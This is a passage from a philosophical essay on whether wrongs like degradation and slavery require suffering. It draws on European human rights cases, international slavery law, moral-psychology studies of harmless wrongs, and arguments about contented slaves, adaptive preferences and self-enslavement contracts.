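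Doctors who saw the brothers on the day of each incident recorded redness on Saïd's cheek and in his ear, and a bruise on Mohamed's cheek. Both officers denied everything, and the Belgian courts dropped the case. At the hearing in Strasbourg, the government's lawyers suggested that the brothers might have slapped themselves.

A chamber of seven judges had ruled unanimously in 2013 that the slaps, even if they took place, did not breach Article 3. *Bouyid v Belgium* (Mavronicola, 2019) quotes their reasoning that each slap was a single thoughtless act by an officer whom the brothers had exasperated, and that it had no serious or lasting effect. The judges called such acts unacceptable but not humiliating enough to breach Article 3.

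The Grand Chamber of 17 judges disagreed. The brothers' marks had appeared while they were in the police station, so the government had to explain the injuries, and it couldn't. By 14 votes to 3, the judges held that the slaps were degrading treatment. The majority said that police officers diminish a person's dignity and breach Article 3 when they use force that his own conduct hasn't made strictly necessary, "whatever the impact on the person in question". This goes further than the Court's 1978 ruling in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* that a court-ordered birching was degrading even though it had no severe or lasting physical effects.

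The judges also reasoned that a slap strikes the face, which expresses a person's individuality and which he uses to communicate. They held that it is enough if the victim is humiliated in his own eyes. They added that a slap from an officer emphasizes his superiority over someone under his control, whom he has a duty to protect. It made no difference that the brothers might have been rude.

The judges declined to call the slaps inhuman because the brothers had only minor injuries and did not show that they had suffered seriously. The Court therefore uses two criteria within a single article. A lack of respect can be enough to make treatment degrading, but treatment must normally cause serious suffering to be inhuman, and even more serious suffering to be torture. Those who think inhuman treatment is gross degradation could reach the same conclusion for a reason the judges did not give, that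 a slap is not grossly degrading.

Judges De Gaetano, Lemmens and Mahoney dissented on this point, though all 17 judges agreed that the Belgian investigation had been inadequate. The dissenters accepted that the slaps diminished the brothers' dignity, but denied that every such act is serious enough to breach Article 3. They complained, as McMahan might have, that the majority wrote at length about dignity without defining it. They feared that treating a slap as a violation would trivialize one of the most fundamental human rights. In a footnote they asked whether European states could no longer deport someone to a country where he risked a single slap.

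Mavronicola defends the majority. She thinks the ruling reflects the unequal power between police officers and the people they deal with, and that violence can be a grave wrong even when it has become banal. She also argues that a ban with no exceptions can still depend on whether force is necessary, because Article 3 forbids only treatment that violates dignity, and necessity helps to determine which uses of force do that. Waldron similarly says that shackling a prisoner degrades him if it is done for no reason, but not if it is done to stop him from attacking someone.

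This answers the objection about necessity well, but it doesn't answer the dissenters' complaint about severity. Their point about deportation is also fair, since the majority's rule was about how officers may behave and gives little guidance about deporting someone who risks being slapped once abroad.

The Bouyid ruling has changed how the European Court of Human Rights decides later cases. *The minimum level of severity test in light of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2024), a non-binding note by the Court's staff, explains that the judges now ask whether treatment was necessary, instead of how severe it was, when someone is wholly under the control of officials. In 2007 the Court had found no breach when police handcuffed a man for four hours without injuring him. In 2020 it held that Bosnian officials had degraded a man by handcuffing him for psychiatric examinations when his conduct hadn't made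 this strictly necessary.

These rulings support the argument that an official can wrong someone who barely suffers. They are weaker evidence that subjugation without suffering can be wrong, because in each case the officials did something to the person. The judges objected to how the police used their control over the Bouyid brothers, not to the control itself.

### Inhumane acts and slavery in international law

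The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists acts that are crimes against humanity when they form part of an attack on civilians. The list includes "other inhumane acts" (Article 7(1)(k)), which must be similar to the other crimes listed and must intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health. Lawyers therefore don't always use "inhumane" in the mild sense that the dictionary gives it. Because serious injury is enough, the provision can also cover acts that cause no suffering. An army doctor who secretly sterilized a woman during an operation would have seriously injured her, even if she felt nothing and never found out.

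Legal definitions of slavery do not mention suffering. Under the Slavery Convention of 1926, a slave is a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers that go with a right of ownership. The Rome Statute defines enslavement in nearly the same words in Article 7(2)(c). Two well-known judgments applied this idea to people whom nobody legally owned.

In *Kunarac* (2002), the appeals judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia upheld the convictions of two Bosnian Serb soldiers for enslaving women and girls. The men had kept them in houses and raped them repeatedly. The judges listed signs of enslavement, such as control of a person's movements and sexuality, measures to prevent escape, and forced labor. Cruel treatment was on the list, but a finding of enslavement did not require it.

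*The Queen v Tang*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 2008, involved less violence. The owner of a brothel in Melbourne held five Thai women who had agreed to come to Australia for sex work. Each had to work off a debt of more than 40,000 Australian dollars. The women had enough to eat and were not locked in, but the owner kept their passports, and they had little real freedom to leave. The judges restored the owner's convictions for slavery. They said that slavery depends on whether another person has and uses the kind of power over someone that an owner would have, and that harsh working conditions alone do not make someone a slave.

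So neither judgment requires harsh treatment for slavery, and *Tang* implies that it isn't sufficient either. But all these women endured serious exploitation, and the judges did not have to decide a case like the kind master's. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg came closer in 1947, when it tried Oswald Pohl, who had run the SS office in charge of concentration camp labor. The judges said that slaves might be well fed and comfortably housed and still be slaves, and that "There is no such thing as benevolent slavery". But they were talking about unpaid forced labor, and the kind master doesn't make the woman work.

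He may even fall outside the modern definition, which requires someone to exercise the powers of an owner. If he gives no orders and never tries to sell her, it is hard to say which power he exercises, though a prosecutor could argue that he exercises one by keeping her when he could let her go. Republicans avoid this difficulty because their view requires only that he have the power.

### What legal definitions can show about morality

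Under these definitions, a court can identify a slave without measuring how much she suffers, and many governments have accepted them. The definitions do not show that owning people would be wrong if it caused no suffering. Bentham could have supported a definition based on ownership simply as a useful rule, since an owner's powers are easier to prove in court than a slave's misery.

Luban and Shue use the term "forensic fallacy" for the mistake of reading a criminal definition as an account of what is bad about the crime. Criminal statutes have to be narrow and precise to be fair to defendants, but a wrong need not have precise boundaries. Someone would commit the fallacy by concluding from the Convention against Torture that suffering is all that is wrong with torture, or from the Slavery Convention that power is all that is wrong with slavery.

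Waldron thinks words like "inhuman" appeal to a conscience that people already share. When he wrote, 164 nations had signed or ratified a treaty that bans inhuman and degrading treatment. He takes this as a sign that every modern moral culture has ideas about how anyone should treat any human being, though he does not claim these ideas are the same everywhere. Even complete agreement would not settle whether relativism is true, and laws that protected slave owners were also once widespread.

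It is just as risky to infer that an act is permissible because no court would condemn it. The three dissenters in *Bouyid* denied that the slaps breached Article 3, but they called the slaps unacceptable and said that such an act should be a crime in a democratic society. A lawyer could likewise conclude that the kind master is not guilty of torture, inhumane acts or even enslavement, and still think he ought to let the woman go.

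## What studies of different cultures show about cruelty and harmless wrongs

Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to measure how far people share the kind of conscience Waldron has in mind. They have asked, for example, whether people everywhere condemn an act only when they think it hurts someone.

### Eating the family dog

The psychologist Elliot Turiel held that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions by looking for harm. A child will say that hitting is wrong in any country, but that wearing jeans to school is wrong only where the school requires a uniform. The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this distinction was Western. In 1987 he and two colleagues reported that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food and dress as universal obligations.

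One of these rules forbade widows to eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues objected that people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite and that a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans presumably also think it wrong to insult one's spouse. So the two groups may have disagreed about how fish affects widows rather than about morality.

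Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to avoid this problem with stories in which nobody gets hurt. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then is too busy to go. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a story given only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

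The researchers interviewed 360 people in Recife, in the poor northeast of Brazil, in Porto Alegre, in its richer south, and in Philadelphia. There were four groups of 30 in each city: richer and poorer adults aged 19 to 26, and richer and poorer children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were all university students. Interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be a bad custom in a country where people often did it. The table gives the adults' answers to the last two questions, averaged over the five stories.

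| Adults | Stop or punish (%) | Bad custom in any country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 19 | 14 |

Class made more difference than country, as Haidt later stressed. Eighty percent of the poorer Philadelphians wanted to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10 percent of the students at a nearby university. But these two groups differed in more than class. The poorer Philadelphians were all Black and the students all white, and they also differed in religion and education. In Porto Alegre, the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other workers in the homes of students who took part, so some of them may have given the answers they thought respectable.

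These differences make it hard to say why the groups disagreed, but Haidt mainly wanted to know whether beliefs about harm could explain everyone's judgments. Adults mentioned a victim in 38 percent of cases. Usually they meant the person who did the act, who might feel guilty or fall ill, and they named someone else in only 13 percent. Haidt and his colleagues then kept only the cases in which a participant had said both that the act hurt nobody and that it would bother them to see it. In those cases, poorer Philadelphians still wanted to stop or punish the person 78 percent of the time, and the students 16 percent.

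This is the study's best evidence, because it relies on what participants said about harm instead of what the researchers assumed. The children's answers support the same conclusion. The children were no more likely than adults to see a victim, yet they called the acts bad customs in 69 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for adults who heard roughly the same stories.

Many people will condemn an act while saying that it hurts nobody, but this doesn't show that they would condemn the kind master. The dead mother is the only person in these stories with an obvious complaint, so most of the stories resemble what Feinberg called harmless wrongdoing. The master's case is different because, if he does wrong, he wrongs the woman he owns. A student who thinks that eating a dead dog is the family's own business could easily object to owning a person, however content that person is.

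In the warm-up for the children, the study's interviewers used slavery as an example of a bad custom and did not begin the interview until the child agreed that it was bad. Almost all the children agreed at once, but the interviewers did not ask whether slavery would still be bad if the slaves were happy.

### Whether people believe that nobody is hurt

Haidt and two other colleagues later used a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on vacation. They use two kinds of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, only 20 percent of participants said at first this was all right. An interviewer then argued against each of their objections, and the figure rose to 32 percent. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew it was. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and concluded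 that people judge by feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average ratings were 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that the sex would not damage their relationship, and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

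Royzman and his colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But all 21 also said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. Most of those who had dropped their objections said they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody were hurt.

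These results are a serious problem for the claim that people condemn Julie and Mark for no reason, but they give less support to the claim that people condemn them because of harm. Five of the seven students who did not disapprove also expected bad consequences for somebody, so that expectation can't be the whole explanation. Doubts about the siblings' relationship were more closely associated with disapproval, since 19 of the 21 students who disapproved had them and only one of the other seven did. Ten students also gave reasons unconnected with harm, such as that incest is immoral in itself. A deontologist would count that as a reason, though not necessarily a good one.

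Psychologists still disagree about dumbfounding. The web page *Moral Dumbfounding* cites work from 2008 and 2023 suggesting that people are more easily dumbfounded while doing another mental task. In the 2008 work, the extra task did not change their judgments. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people have less trouble defending a judgment about the person than one about the act. For example, someone who can't explain why using the chicken was wrong may easily defend his opinion of the man who did it.

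Researchers surveying people about the kind master would face the same difficulty. They would have to ask respondents whether they believed that he would never interfere, and then look only at the answers of those who believed it.

### The theory that people always perceive harm

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward went further in 2014, arguing that people perceive harm in everything they consider wrong. They asked people whether acts such as masturbation had victims, and those who had to answer quickly saw more victims than those with time to think. If people invented victims only to justify themselves, those with more time should have seen more.

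In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Schein and Gray turned this into a general theory. On their view, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, provokes a bad feeling and seems harmful. An act seems harmful to the extent that people perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. For example, people who read that a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" judge that he did something wrong, although "gish" is not a word.

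Harm here means whatever the observer perceives as damage, not an actual setback to someone's interests. The damage can be physical destruction, mental suffering or "spiritual defilement", and the victim can be a group, a future generation or the environment. Schein and Gray mention Anita Bryant, an American campaigner against gay rights in the 1970s, who believed that such rights would destroy children's souls and eventually bankrupt the nation. They would say that she and her opponents both cared about harm but disagreed about what caused it.

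A critique published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology argues that Gray and his colleagues switch between a weak claim and a strong one. In the weak claim, harm includes damage to a soul or an institution, so nearly everyone who condemns an act will perceive some. The strong claim limits harm to pain or injury to a particular victim, and Haidt's participants who condemned acts they called harmless are evidence against it. Schein and Gray answer that such people deny the harm only after reflection, and that their quick reactions show that they perceive it. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute by asking people what they think.

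The theory also implies that perceived harm and condemnation reinforce each other, because people who already think an act is wrong start to see victims. So if people see victims in an act they condemn, we can't tell from that alone whether the condemnation or the perception of harm came first.

Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, surveyed 700 American adults about unhealthy living. Those who thought it hurt other people were much more likely to consider health a moral matter. Once the researchers had accounted for this belief, beliefs about harm to oneself or to society made no significant difference, and neither did being easily disgusted. In two further experiments, the researchers varied how harmful a health behavior was to others, and participants moralized it more when it was more harmful. This is good evidence that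 perceived harm can cause condemnation, but it doesn't show that nothing else can. Findings about health behaviors such as smoking also may not apply to acts like cleaning a bathroom with a flag.

Another study, *'It's not just immoral!'* (2025), found that people's ratings of how wrong an act was matched their ratings of harm more closely than their ratings of any other kind of violation. But most of the acts violated several kinds of norm at once, as acts in ordinary life usually do. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, conclude from a review of the research that moral judgments differ across cultures but share a focus on harm.

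Even if Schein and Gray are right, this would not support the view that only suffering makes acts wrong, because a definition of harm broad enough to cover everything people condemn also covers most of what philosophers have proposed as an alternative to suffering. A republican who says that a master damages his slave's standing perceives harm in their sense, and so does a Kantian who says that he violates her independence.

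### How much societies agree

Most of these studies had American participants. According to *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans* (2021), psychologists rarely recruit participants in Africa, where 17 percent of the world's people live. Three larger projects included people from other countries.

In a 2015 study, Daniel Fessler and his colleagues asked people in seven societies, five of them small-scale, whether acts such as theft and violence would be as bad if they had happened long ago or far away, or if an important local person had said they were all right. On average, people judged the acts less severely under these conditions. This seems to contradict Turiel's view that people consider harmful acts wrong wherever they happen and whatever the authorities say. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa replied that most participants still called the acts bad, only less bad.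 Fessler's team answered that they had never claimed otherwise, since their hypothesis was about severity, so both sides can accept the data.

In a 2016 study led by H. Clark Barrett, 322 people in ten societies heard about someone who stole, injured another person, poisoned a water supply or ate a forbidden food, either on purpose or by accident. People in every society gave some weight to intent, but the amount varied a great deal. It mattered most in Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village and least on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Yasawans think it improper to speculate about what goes on in other people's heads, so they may have been reluctant to discuss intent rather than indifferent to it. In a later study, Rita McNamara and colleagues found that Yasawans gave intent more weight after being prompted to think about people's thoughts.

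This variation matters for definitions of cruelty because Regan distinguished the surgeon from the sadist by their attitudes, and people who pay less attention to attitudes may draw that line in a different place. Some psychologists also think that intent counts for less when an act is impure than when it is harmful. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) repeats one of the earlier studies to test a simpler explanation, that the impure acts in these experiments are just milder and weirder than the harmful ones.

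The strongest evidence for agreement is a 2019 analysis of ethnographic writing on 60 societies by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They searched for seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 passages that judged such behavior morally, 961 called it good. The exception was from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could be admirable because it showed that a man was not afraid of them.

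This is impressive, but the search covered only cooperation, so it couldn't show how far societies agree about food, sex or the gods. Ethnographers wrote the passages, often after talking to a few important men. Few of the societies had evidence for all seven kinds of behavior, so calling all seven universal takes some extrapolation.

Deference to superiors is on the list. If agreement among societies were enough to show that something is good, people who object to kind masters would have to explain why so many societies praise deference. They could reply that deferring to an elder is different from belonging to someone, or that superiors had more influence over what ethnographers heard. Both replies are reasonable, but they evaluate the agreement instead of accepting it as proof.

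### A birching on the Isle of Man

Surveys collect people's verdicts on a cruel-looking practice, but those verdicts may differ because people disagree about the facts, about which suffering is justified, or about whether suffering is what matters. *Tyrer v. United Kingdom*, a 1978 European Court of Human Rights case about birching, involves all three disagreements.

Anthony Tyrer was 15 when he pleaded guilty to assaulting an older pupil at his school on the Isle of Man. A juvenile court sentenced him to three strokes of the birch. Officers at a police station made him take down his trousers and underpants and bend over a table. Two of them held him while a third struck him. The birch raised his skin without cutting it, and he was sore for about a week and a half.

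The government's lawyers argued that birching deterred crime and that most islanders supported it. Statistics might settle whether it deters, but the judges didn't try to find out, because they thought a degrading punishment remained degrading even if it worked. They added that people might think birching deterred precisely because it degraded. They held, by six votes to one, that birching breached Article 3.

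The majority based this on "institutionalised violence", in which the state treated a boy as an object in the power of the authorities, rather than on the amount of pain. They agreed that Tyrer had not suffered enough for the punishment to count as torture or as inhuman. The later *Bouyid* ruling about the two slaps used similar reasoning. A defender of the suffering view could agree that the state should not birch boys, but would have to give a different reason.

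Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice dissented. He admitted that his upbringing might have influenced his view, because masters and prefects had regularly beaten boys at his school. He recalled that a boy often preferred a beating to spending a fine summer evening copying out lines, and that nobody felt degraded by being beaten. The majority could reply that boys can get used to degrading treatment, but that reply requires a standard of degradation that doesn't depend on how the boys feel.

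Fitzmaurice's boys also raise the question of which suffering is justified. In *In Defense of Flogging* (2011), the criminologist Peter Moskos asks readers whether they would rather have ten lashes or five years in prison. Many would choose the lashes, yet most Western countries forbid flogging and imprison people for long periods. The anthropologist Talal Asad argued in 1996 that modern states have only ever opposed suffering they consider gratuitous, and that they accept a great deal of other suffering in wars and prisons. He also pointed out that some people seek pain, such as in religious penance, and do not regard it as something done to them.

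Asad's examples show that opponents of cruelty apply their standard inconsistently. This could mean that the standard is only a local preference, or equally that prisons are crueler than people admit. Bentham would have welcomed the second conclusion, since he thought all punishment was an evil that only its good effects could justify.

In 1992, the Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im discussed the punishment of cutting off a thief's hand under Islamic law. He wanted Muslims to restrict it severely, but he thought a believer could not call it cruel, because the Qur'an prescribes it and the offender who suffers it may escape a worse punishment after death. He concluded that lasting change has to come from arguments within Islamic societies, which outsiders can contribute to but should not dictate.

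Like the disagreement about widows and fish, this one is partly about facts. If amputation saved a thief from far greater suffering in the next life, even Bentham would have a reason to approve of it. But a believer who would obey God's command regardless of how much the thief suffered also disagrees with Bentham about what makes an act right. An-Na'im's critics can ask what his approach offers a thief who doesn't share the faith and loses his hand while the discussion continues.

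### Genital cutting

Shweder's best-known later work concerns the cutting of girls' genitals, which Rachels condemned. The practices range from a small nick to removing the external genitals and sewing the opening nearly shut. In a 2000 essay, Shweder argued that activists had exaggerated the damage. He relied on a review by Carla Obermeyer, who had found little good evidence for many of the medical claims. He also relied on the anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu, who grew up mostly in the United States, underwent excision as an adult in Sierra Leone, and denied that it had deprived her of sexual pleasure.

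Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, replied that Obermeyer had set the standard of proof too high and that weak evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. In 2006, a World Health Organization study group published better evidence from 28,393 women who gave birth in six African countries. Women with the more extensive forms of cutting had more Caesareans and severe bleeding, and more of their babies died. The group estimated that cutting led to one or two extra baby deaths per hundred births. It found no clear increase in these risks for women with the least extensive form it studied. This evidence supports the critics on the more severe practices, but Shweder's doubts are more plausible for the milder ones.

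Supporters also say the pain has a purpose. In Ahmadu's account, initiation makes a girl a woman and earns her the respect of other women, and Shweder compares it to the circumcision of boys, which many Western parents accept. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum denies that the two are comparable in most cases. She says adults usually hold down a child who can't consent, the operation permanently removes a capacity, and the custom is closely linked to men's control over women.

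If critics of female genital cutting objected only because girls suffer, a painless and harmless cut should satisfy them. In 2010, the American Academy of Pediatrics came close to proposing one when it suggested that the law might let doctors offer families a ritual nick, less extensive than male circumcision, to keep them from seeking something worse elsewhere. A utilitarian could see the point, but opponents protested that the nick would legitimize the practice, and the Academy withdrew its statement within weeks.

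Some of the protesters feared that permitting a nick might make it harder to end severe cutting. Others thought that nobody should mark a girl's body to show what her community expects of her, however little it hurts. The philosopher Brian Earp objects more generally that children of either sex have a claim to decide for themselves, when they are old enough, whether anyone cuts their genitals. His principle forbids the painless nick, but it also forbids circumcising boys, which many of the nick's opponents accept.

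### From how people judge to what is wrong

To conclude from these findings that something is wrong, we need a further premise about why people's judgments matter, and philosophers will disagree about what it should be. Someone who thinks that widely shared judgments are probably true can use Curry's results, but then faces the problem about deference. A relativist like Harman thinks that what people accept, or would accept if they reasoned well, helps determine which demands apply to them. For him, a survey is fairly direct evidence of those demands, though Royzman's study of students shows that an interviewer can get people to disown reasons they still hold.

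A third premise is that we should discount judgments that come from an unreliable source. Hedonists may say this about disgust, which plausibly influenced the verdicts on the chicken. But J. J. C. Smart used the same idea to explain away disgust at his happy sadist, and Hare used something like it against people's horror at Juba. Strong feeling alone can't be a reason to discount these reactions, or we would have to discount horror at torture too. Hedonists have to show that horror at suffering is reliable while horror at ownership isn't. Asking more people in more countries wouldn't show that, because both reactions are common and the dispute is about which to trust.

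## Whether a subject's contentment removes the wrong

Surveys about cruelty and harmless wrongs mostly record what onlookers think, but if a master wrongs his slave, the complaint is the slave's. Defenders of American slavery said that the slaves had no complaint. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, claimed in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that Southern slaves were "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He said that masters looked after their slaves in childhood and old age, and that no factory owner did the same for his workers.

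### The contented slave

Runaways were hard to reconcile with this claim. Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, suggested in 1851 that slaves who ran away had a disease he named drapetomania. But if cheerfulness shows that slavery suits people and escape is only a symptom, nothing a slave does could show that slavery doesn't suit her.

Frederick Douglass thought that visitors were wrong to conclude that slaves were contented. In his *Narrative* (1845), he tells of a slave who met his owner, Colonel Lloyd, on the road, failed to recognize him, and told him that the colonel treated him badly. A few weeks later the colonel sold him to a trader from Georgia. Slaves learned from such cases to tell strangers that they were contented and that their masters were kind. Northerners also took the slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, but Douglass said that they sang most when they were most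 unhappy.

Douglass did not deny that a slave could be contented, but he thought somebody had to make him so. "To make a contented slave," he wrote, "it is necessary to make a thoughtless one." In Baltimore, Hugh Auld forbade his wife to teach the young Douglass to read, partly because he thought reading would make the boy discontented. Auld was right, because once Douglass could read, he understood his position so clearly that he sometimes envied the slaves who couldn't.

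Anyone who objects to slavery only because it makes people unhappy should count Auld's ban in his favor, at least if Douglass had had no chance of escaping. Douglass could object on other grounds because, according to Buccola (2015), he based human rights on people's capacities to reason, understand morality, choose, and think of themselves as having a past and a future. A master who keeps slaves ignorant so that they stay happy damages these capacities. Neither this objection nor Morton's similar one applies to a kind master who educates his slave.

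### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

People can also lose interest in what they can't have even when no one planned that they would. The theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and comes to believe they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new preference adaptive. Unlike a Stoic who trains himself to want less, the fox doesn't choose to change his mind or notice that he has.

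Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if others eat the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them. Similarly, a master could refuse his slave's requests until she wanted only what he would allow, and he would then frustrate none of her wishes.

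The economist Amartya Sen found what he took to be a real example in a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows, who were badly deprived, were so much healthier. He thought it more likely that they had learned to expect little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government program gave them something to compare their lives with. Both concluded that governments should look at what people can do and be, including whether they can eat properly and move about freely, and not just at how satisfied they feel.

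These examples are good evidence that people can misjudge their own health, because a doctor can check it, but we have no similar way to check whether a contented servant undervalues her freedom.

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating deprived people as unable to judge their own lives. What looks like acceptance is often a trade-off. A woman who always lets her husband eat first may do so to keep the peace for her children, and may know exactly what she is giving up. Even someone who has adapted to one deprivation can be a good judge of everything else. Khader therefore thinks a suspicious preference gives outsiders a reason to talk to the person to find out what she wants, but does not entitle them to overrule her.

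### Telling an adapted preference from an ordinary one

Everyone adapts to limits, usually without loss. Nussbaum notes that children who want to fly like birds grow out of it and are probably better off. So a preference is not suspect merely because it came from restricted options.

One could test whether a preference is adaptive by widening the person's options. Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do, whereas preferences that come from learning last. If the fox who called the grapes sour asks for them as soon as someone lowers the branch, he had only talked himself out of wanting them. The test is less reliable for a woman who has spent forty years in one household. She might refuse to leave because all her friends live there, which is an ordinary reason to stay, but she has no friends elsewhere because she could never leave.

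How the preference arose doesn't settle the matter either. Garnett points out in *Ghost-Written Lives* that people can acquire submissive values through the same education and upbringing that give them the rest of their values, and can endorse them on reflection. Such values need not differ from anyone else's deepest commitments, either in their history or in the person's attitude to them.

Khader looks at what the preference is for. She counts a preference as worryingly adaptive if it is inconsistent with people's basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and they would probably not have formed it in better ones. This definition covers the malnourished women but not the children who give up flying. But to apply it to the kind master's slave, we must already know that freedom is part of flourishing, which a hedonist denies. Calling her contentment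 adaptive therefore can't prove that she is wronged, though it can stop the master from using her contentment as proof that she isn't.

### Hill's deferential wife

Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1973) describes a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he likes and makes love whenever he is in the mood. When he wants a better job in another city, she moves there and hardly considers her own friendships. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she thinks they matter less than his. She is happy and proud of how she lives.

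Hill calls the wife servile. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, he explains that people can lack self-respect by failing to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they are anyone's equal or because they know it and care too little about it. The wife might know that she has as much say as her husband about where they live but not think it worth using. A woman who moves for her husband's job because he moved for hers last time is not servile, and neither is a man who flatters a bigoted employer to keep his job while knowing that he is the employer's equal.

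Hill objects that the wife does not regard herself as her husband's equal, which can be true even if she is happy. Her happiness would be a good answer to a different objection, that her marriage makes her miserable.

Hill admits that the charge is puzzling. If she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain, and it sounds absurd to say that she violates her own rights. Drawing on Kant, he answers that morality gives everyone equal rights, and that a person who respects morality must care about her own equal rights too. Stark (1997) writes in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* that Hill thinks failing to value one's moral rights violates a duty to oneself.

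Garnett makes the case more useful by supposing that the husband does not threaten his wife and may have no legal or social power to make her do anything. She is then almost the opposite of the kind master's slave, who is under her master's power but need not care what he wants. Pettit's theory does not explain what is wrong with the marriage, because the husband cannot interfere with his wife at will.

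Garnett thinks the wife's deference itself lets her husband rule her. She treats his wishes as strong reasons to act, whatever they are. This differs from love, since a loving wife might refuse to buy her husband the cigarettes he wants. Garnett accepts that a woman can freely choose such a marriage, but he thinks she is then choosing a life in which she governs herself less. A politician can likewise decide for herself to hire a ghostwriter, but that doesn't make her the author of the book.

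### Whether this condemns the victim

Many readers feel that Hill criticizes the wrong person, because he faults the wife for failing in a duty though the husband benefits from the marriage. Other philosophers have gone further and argued that oppressed people have a duty to resist. *Morality of Resisting Oppression* (Smith 2020) discusses Daniel Silvermint, who bases this duty on a duty to one's own well-being, and Carol Hay, who bases it on self-respect. Hay calls the duty imperfect, which in Kant's terminology means that people have some choice about how and when to fulfill it. For example, a woman whose husband would beat her for arguing need not argue.

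Hill can also say that failing in a duty is different from deserving blame. If everyone has taught the wife since childhood that she is inferior, she has an excellent excuse, though her teachers may not. According to *What's a Woman Worth?*, philosophers generally agree that all persons have a right to this kind of self-respect, and that it is objectionable for a person or a society to prevent them from having it.

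In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill had directly accused men of wanting a wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one", and of using women's whole education to achieve this. Hill's idea is more convincing when we likewise treat the wife's low opinion of herself as a reason to complain about the people who produced it, and about a husband who knows of it and takes advantage.

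### Agreeing to be a slave

A person can be content with something without having consented to it. A patient may be delighted with the results of an operation that nobody asked him about, but the surgeon still needed his permission. The kind master's slave is content with her position but never agreed to it. Suppose instead that she had been free and had signed a contract to become his slave for life.

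In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void. We normally let people make their own bargains because we respect their liberty, and because a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself gives up his later choices, which would have been evidence of whether slavery suits him. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". Under this rule, a person may still obey another for as long as he likes, but no court will send him back if he leaves.

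One might object that people often make irrevocable choices. A woman who gives away a kidney can't get it back, but she doesn't give the recipient any power over what she does next. Soldiers are a harder case, because they can't simply leave when they change their minds. Mill could allow enlistment for a limited term, though he suspected that only contracts about money should be completely binding.

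Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery. If a woman owns herself as she owns a car, she can sell herself, and a government that refuses to recognize the sale overrules her. Murray Rothbard, also a libertarian, disagreed. He thought that people can hand over their goods and labor but not their will, so a promise of lifelong obedience transfers nothing. But the buyer needs only a legal right to use force if she disobeys, and a law could give him that right.

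The better reason for siding with Mill is that enforcing the contract would require officials to hunt down a woman who now refuses to be a slave, on the ground that she once agreed to it. Nozick can answer that courts make debtors pay after they have changed their minds. But a debtor owes a fixed sum and still makes his other decisions himself, whereas a slave has to provide whatever her master later asks for.

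Consent can make many things permissible, including surgery, boxing and dull work, as long as people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable way out. It is a weaker justification when someone agrees because she thinks she is worth less than other people. Hill argued in his 1973 essay that such consent does not release others from their duties to her.

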